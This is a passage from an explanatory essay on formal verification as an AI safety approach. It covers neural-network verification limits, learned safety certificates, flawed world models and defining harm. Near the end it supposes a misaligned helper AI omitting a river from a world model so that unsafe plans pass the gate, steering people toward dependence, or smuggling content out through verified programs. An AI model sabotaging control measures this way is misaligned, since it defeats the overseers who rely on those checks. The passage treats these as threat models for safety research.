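A network with two neurons is enough to show the difficulty. It takes a number x and calculates

a = max(0, x), b = max(0, x − 1), y = a − b.

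Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1 when x is between 0 and 2. Tracking the range of each quantity separately, as the Linux verifier does, shows only that a is between 0 and 2 and b between 0 and 1, so y is between −1 and 2.

Splitting the problem into cases gives the exact answer. If x is at most 1, then b = 0 and y = x, which is at most 1. If x is greater than 1, then y = x − (x − 1) = 1. But each neuron can be on or off, so n neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 10³⁰ for 100 neurons. Solvers can rule out many cases together, but large language models have billions of parameters.

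In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a maintainer of the software-testing library Hypothesis calls model weights "completely intractable to reason about". The speaker adds that a proof can't treat a network's rounded numbers as exact, because rounding errors cause bugs, and that the property people care about in a chatbot, such as not helping terrorists, isn't a range of numbers.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect to avoid the problem by not using neural networks in most powerful deployed systems. A network would learn how to do a task, and an AI would then turn the method into ordinary code with a proof. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy example in which a program extracted a method for adding numbers from a trained network and wrote it in Python. His team then proved in Dafny that it adds any numbers correctly, not only those in the training data. Addition has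 a short, exact description, but it is far from clear that recognising a pedestrian does.

Dalrymple and colleagues see an advantage in leaving the network as it is and making only the world model readable. They compare this to chess, where the rules are much simpler than a program that plays well. A gate can use the rules to reject illegal moves without analyzing how the program chooses them. Similarly, people may be able to specify that a car mustn't hit anyone even if they can't specify which patterns of pixels show a person.

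### Certificates that a machine learns

A network that controls a machine may have to act too quickly for a new proof each time. One certificate can then cover all its future actions. The Lyapunov functions from the previous section, which are zero at rest and positive everywhere else, are certificates of this kind. If a system moves in steps, from state x to state f(x), such a function V must fall at every step until the system is at rest:

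V(f(x)) < V(x) for every x except the resting state.

If V and f are continuous and the system can't leave some bounded region, these conditions ensure that it approaches rest.

When a suitable formula is too hard to find, developers can train a second network to act as V. The training program adjusts V until the conditions hold at a set of sample states. A checker then searches for a state where they fail. If it finds one, it adds that state to the samples and training resumes. This repeats until the checker proves that no such state exists. The proof is needed because conditions that hold at a million samples may still fail at states between them.

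Systems with random behaviour need a different condition. Suppose a cart stands 1 metre from its dock and 9 metres from the edge of a platform. At each step, it moves 1 metre towards the dock with probability 2/3. With probability 1/3, its wheels slip and it moves 1 metre towards the edge. It stops when it reaches the dock. Let x be its distance from the dock, so the edge is at x = 10, and let V(x) = 2ˣ/2¹⁰. Before the cart reaches the dock or the edge, the expected value of V after the next step is

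⅔ · V(x − 1) + ⅓ · V(x + 1) = ⅓ · V(x) + ⅔ · V(x) = V(x).

A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its current value. If it is also never negative, the probability that it ever reaches 1 is at most its starting value. Since V is 1 at the edge, the probability that the cart falls off is at most V(1) = 2/1,024, or 0.195%, just within the limit of 0.2%. The true probability is about 0.098%, so this simple certificate overstates the risk by a factor of about two.

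Now suppose that the wheels may slip with a probability as high as 3/8. The expected next value can then be 17/16 of V(x), so the certificate is no longer valid, and the true risk can be as high as 0.41%. This is where a range such as 0.1% to 0.4% might come from: a small uncertainty about the wheels makes a fourfold difference to the risk. A cautious verifier needs a certificate that works for the whole range, such as

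V(x) = ((5/3)ˣ − 1)/((5/3)¹⁰ − 1).

It starts at 0.41%, so the gate rejects the plan. This certificate remains valid even if the probability of slipping varies between steps, as long as that probability never exceeds 3/8. A certificate can also prove that a system reaches its goal, if the certificate's expected value falls by at least some minimum amount at each step until the system gets there.

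The cart has only 11 possible positions, so its certificate is easy to check. A machine described by six numbers, each with 100 possible values, has 10¹² states, and one described by ten such numbers has 10²⁰. Checkers can handle many states together, but large systems are still difficult to check. Ammann considers learned certificates promising for systems like a power grid with a neural controller, but her thesis gives no example of that size.

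Her reading list also includes *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2025), which applies the idea to individual answers. The model learns to convince a fixed verifier that each answer is right. For example, if the question is the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198, the model could answer 18 and supply the numbers 4 and −5. The verifier checks that 18 divides both numbers and that

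4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18.

Any common divisor of 252 and 198 must also divide the left-hand side, so none can be greater than 18. The model may get other questions wrong, but the verifier will reject any wrong answer.

### If the world model is wrong

There is no such simple test for whether a plan is safe in reality. Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used a formal tool to show that the software on the Perseverance Mars lander wouldn't fail because of its own bugs, but they had no proof that the craft would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis he cites attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

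Dickson thinks that the most serious threats from AI are also the hardest to model. He argues that predicting how a new virus would affect people would require simulating it in a whole human body over years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes, while a body has about 36 trillion cells. The measurements needed for such a model would also be scarce. Google took years to map one-millionth of a human brain, and the map takes up 1.4 petabytes.

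In a comment published with Dickson's essay, a reader objects that the proposal was narrower than the one Dickson criticizes. Dalrymple and colleagues mention DNA synthesis machines that provably can't make certain pathogens. A proof that a machine refuses every sequence on a list is an ordinary proof about a program, but it offers no protection against a virus that isn't on the list. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose an AI that keeps the risk of harmful use below a limit for any given sequence, and Dickson's criticism applies to that broader proposal.

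But proofs don't always need detailed simulations. The reservoir proof holds for any pattern of rain within the limit, so it doesn't require a weather forecast. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people in a similar way, by listing a range of things they might do and proving that the plan is safe in every case. A wider range rules out more of the AI's options. For example, a car that must be safe even if any pedestrian might jump in front of it could hardly drive through a town.

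Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is only partly convincing. The AI's own model may be in a network that nobody can read, and Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a model of human behaviour may not be both accurate and readable. An attacker also needs to predict the effects of only one successful plan, while a guarantee has to cover every plan the gate might approve.

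Their better reply is that all safety methods depend on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. A regulator can then dispute the limit of 2 metres, and a monitor can test it. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* replies that this only moves the problem, and would rather study the threats directly. But somebody has to study floods to choose the limit, so the two kinds of work overlap. Monitoring is more useful for threats that can still be stopped once detected. Extra water in a reservoir may leave time to open the outlet, but nobody can recall a virus after its release.

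### Defining harm

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" is vague and that people disagree about borderline cases. They consider requiring a chatbot never to give advice it believes is harmful, but that would take a reliable way to find out what the chatbot believes.

Replacing harm with something measurable creates another problem. The number of reported injuries may be a good measure until an AI tries to reduce it, because discouraging reports would also lower the number. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Misinformation is no easier to define. Dickson notes that even a genuine photograph can mislead people out of context.

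One option is to train a network on human judgements of harm and use it in the specification. The verifier can then prove that a plan avoids whatever the network labels harmful, but the labels may be wrong, and an AI that searches many plans may find one that causes harm the network fails to label.

Tegmark and Omohundro would start with easier requirements, such as keeping anyone without valid credentials out of a computer, and leave ones like "don't drive humanity extinct" for later. Even the easier requirements must be specified carefully, as the timing attack on the password checker showed, but people can define a break-in much more precisely than harm. Dalrymple and colleagues add that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the AI should do, and that AIs can help by finding cases where two proposed specifications disagree.

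Somebody has to choose the permitted level of risk, such as the 0.2% in the example above, because mathematics can't determine it. Dalrymple and colleagues think that society should ideally decide such limits together, and Ammann wants research on how to combine the preferences of people who disagree.

### Proofs that don't protect anyone

In *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, an undated dialogue on the website Arbital, Yudkowsky objects that even a perfectly safe theorem prover might not be much use. Alice keeps adding restrictions to an AI, and Bob keeps finding ways around them. Eventually the AI is allowed to prove only theorems that people have chosen in advance, and its proofs go to a verifier that outputs 0 or 1 and is then destroyed. Bob agrees that this "might actually work", but says the system is "now useless".

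Alice suggests asking about the Riemann Hypothesis, and Bob asks how that would save the world. Alpöge's proof gives no reason to think it would. Bob adds that AI safety researchers spend most of their time looking for the right theorems, not proving them. If the AI could suggest theorems too, it could influence the design of future AIs.

In a 2021 debate quoted in *Pivotal acts from Math AIs*, Yudkowsky says that if proving a theorem could save the world, building an AI to prove it would become the obvious line of research. He thinks a superhuman theorem prover without goals of its own might be much easier to build than other powerful AIs, but he doesn't know of a suitable theorem.

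Verified software is a partial answer. A theorem about a program is useful because people can run the program. Tegmark and Omohundro want to use verified software to protect computers, private data and critical infrastructure. They note that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was "00000000". In 2025, ARIA was considering a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. These systems now use the internet to send messages that once travelled over dedicated wires.

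Such software would make attacks by people or AIs harder. But the AI would now output a program instead of a single 0 or 1. A program can have many behaviours that its specification doesn't mention, so Bob's worry about what an AI might smuggle out applies again. A verified firewall also can't stop an AI from persuading an employee to hand over a password. Yudkowsky was looking for something that would prevent a catastrophe, and proofs can therefore do only part of that, by blocking some of the routes to one.

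### Competitors without a gate

An AI that needs proofs before it may act has to wait for them and give up some useful actions, so a competitor without that requirement may act faster. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* also expresses doubt that verified software can compete with machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. It argues that limiting AI to making verified tools wouldn't last, because somebody would soon ask a tool which action to take next and carry out its answers in a loop.

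Dalrymple and colleagues reply that much of the cost might be paid only once. As an invented example, if testing cost £10 million for each new AI, and a gate cost £100 million to build and £1 million to apply to each one, the gate would become cheaper in total with the twelfth AI. However, the loss from rejecting useful actions doesn't shrink in this way.

A law could require everyone to use a gate. In his talk, Tegmark proposes banning artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, much as governments ban drugs that haven't met safety standards. He and Omohundro want all makers of sufficiently powerful chips to enforce such a rule in hardware. This would need worldwide agreement, and chips already in use wouldn't have the check.

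Dalrymple and colleagues hope that certificates would make agreement easier, because countries that distrust each other could check the same proof. They compare this to nuclear treaties, which work partly because each side can verify what the other is doing. Dickson objects that it is hard to confirm that a proof matches the actual product, and he thinks it is even harder for a chatbot accessed over the internet. Countries would need continuous inspections, and he doubts that AI companies would accept them. Nuclear treaties also rely on inspections, so the need for them would make an agreement more expensive but not impossible.

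A power company could put a gatekeeper on its own AI without waiting for an international agreement, which Ammann thinks has become less likely. This would protect the grid from that AI's mistakes, but not from an AI that someone else runs without a gatekeeper.

### How far the helpers must be trustworthy

As Tegmark and Omohundro point out, a proof can be valid whether or not the AI that wrote it is aligned, meaning that the AI's aims match those of the people it works for. Dalrymple and colleagues would further limit the danger from a misaligned proof writer by training it only on mathematics and computer science and letting it interact only with a theorem prover. It would then know little about the outside world and have few ways to affect it.

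An AI that helps to write the world model can't be so ignorant, because it needs to know about rivers, rain and dams to model the reservoir. A hostile AI could leave out a river, and the gate would then approve plans that have valid proofs but might cause a flood. Even with a correct model, the AI chooses which of the many acceptable plans to propose, and it could favour those that make people more dependent on it.

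Ammann still considers it an open question how much people can rely on such helpers. Her programme is still monitoring whether alignment methods work as AIs become more capable, and whether it should assume that the most advanced models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. If they don't, people may have to build and check world models with much less help. Dickson accepted in 2024 that AI would probably make proofs easier, but he thought many of the greatest difficulties lay in modelling and specification.
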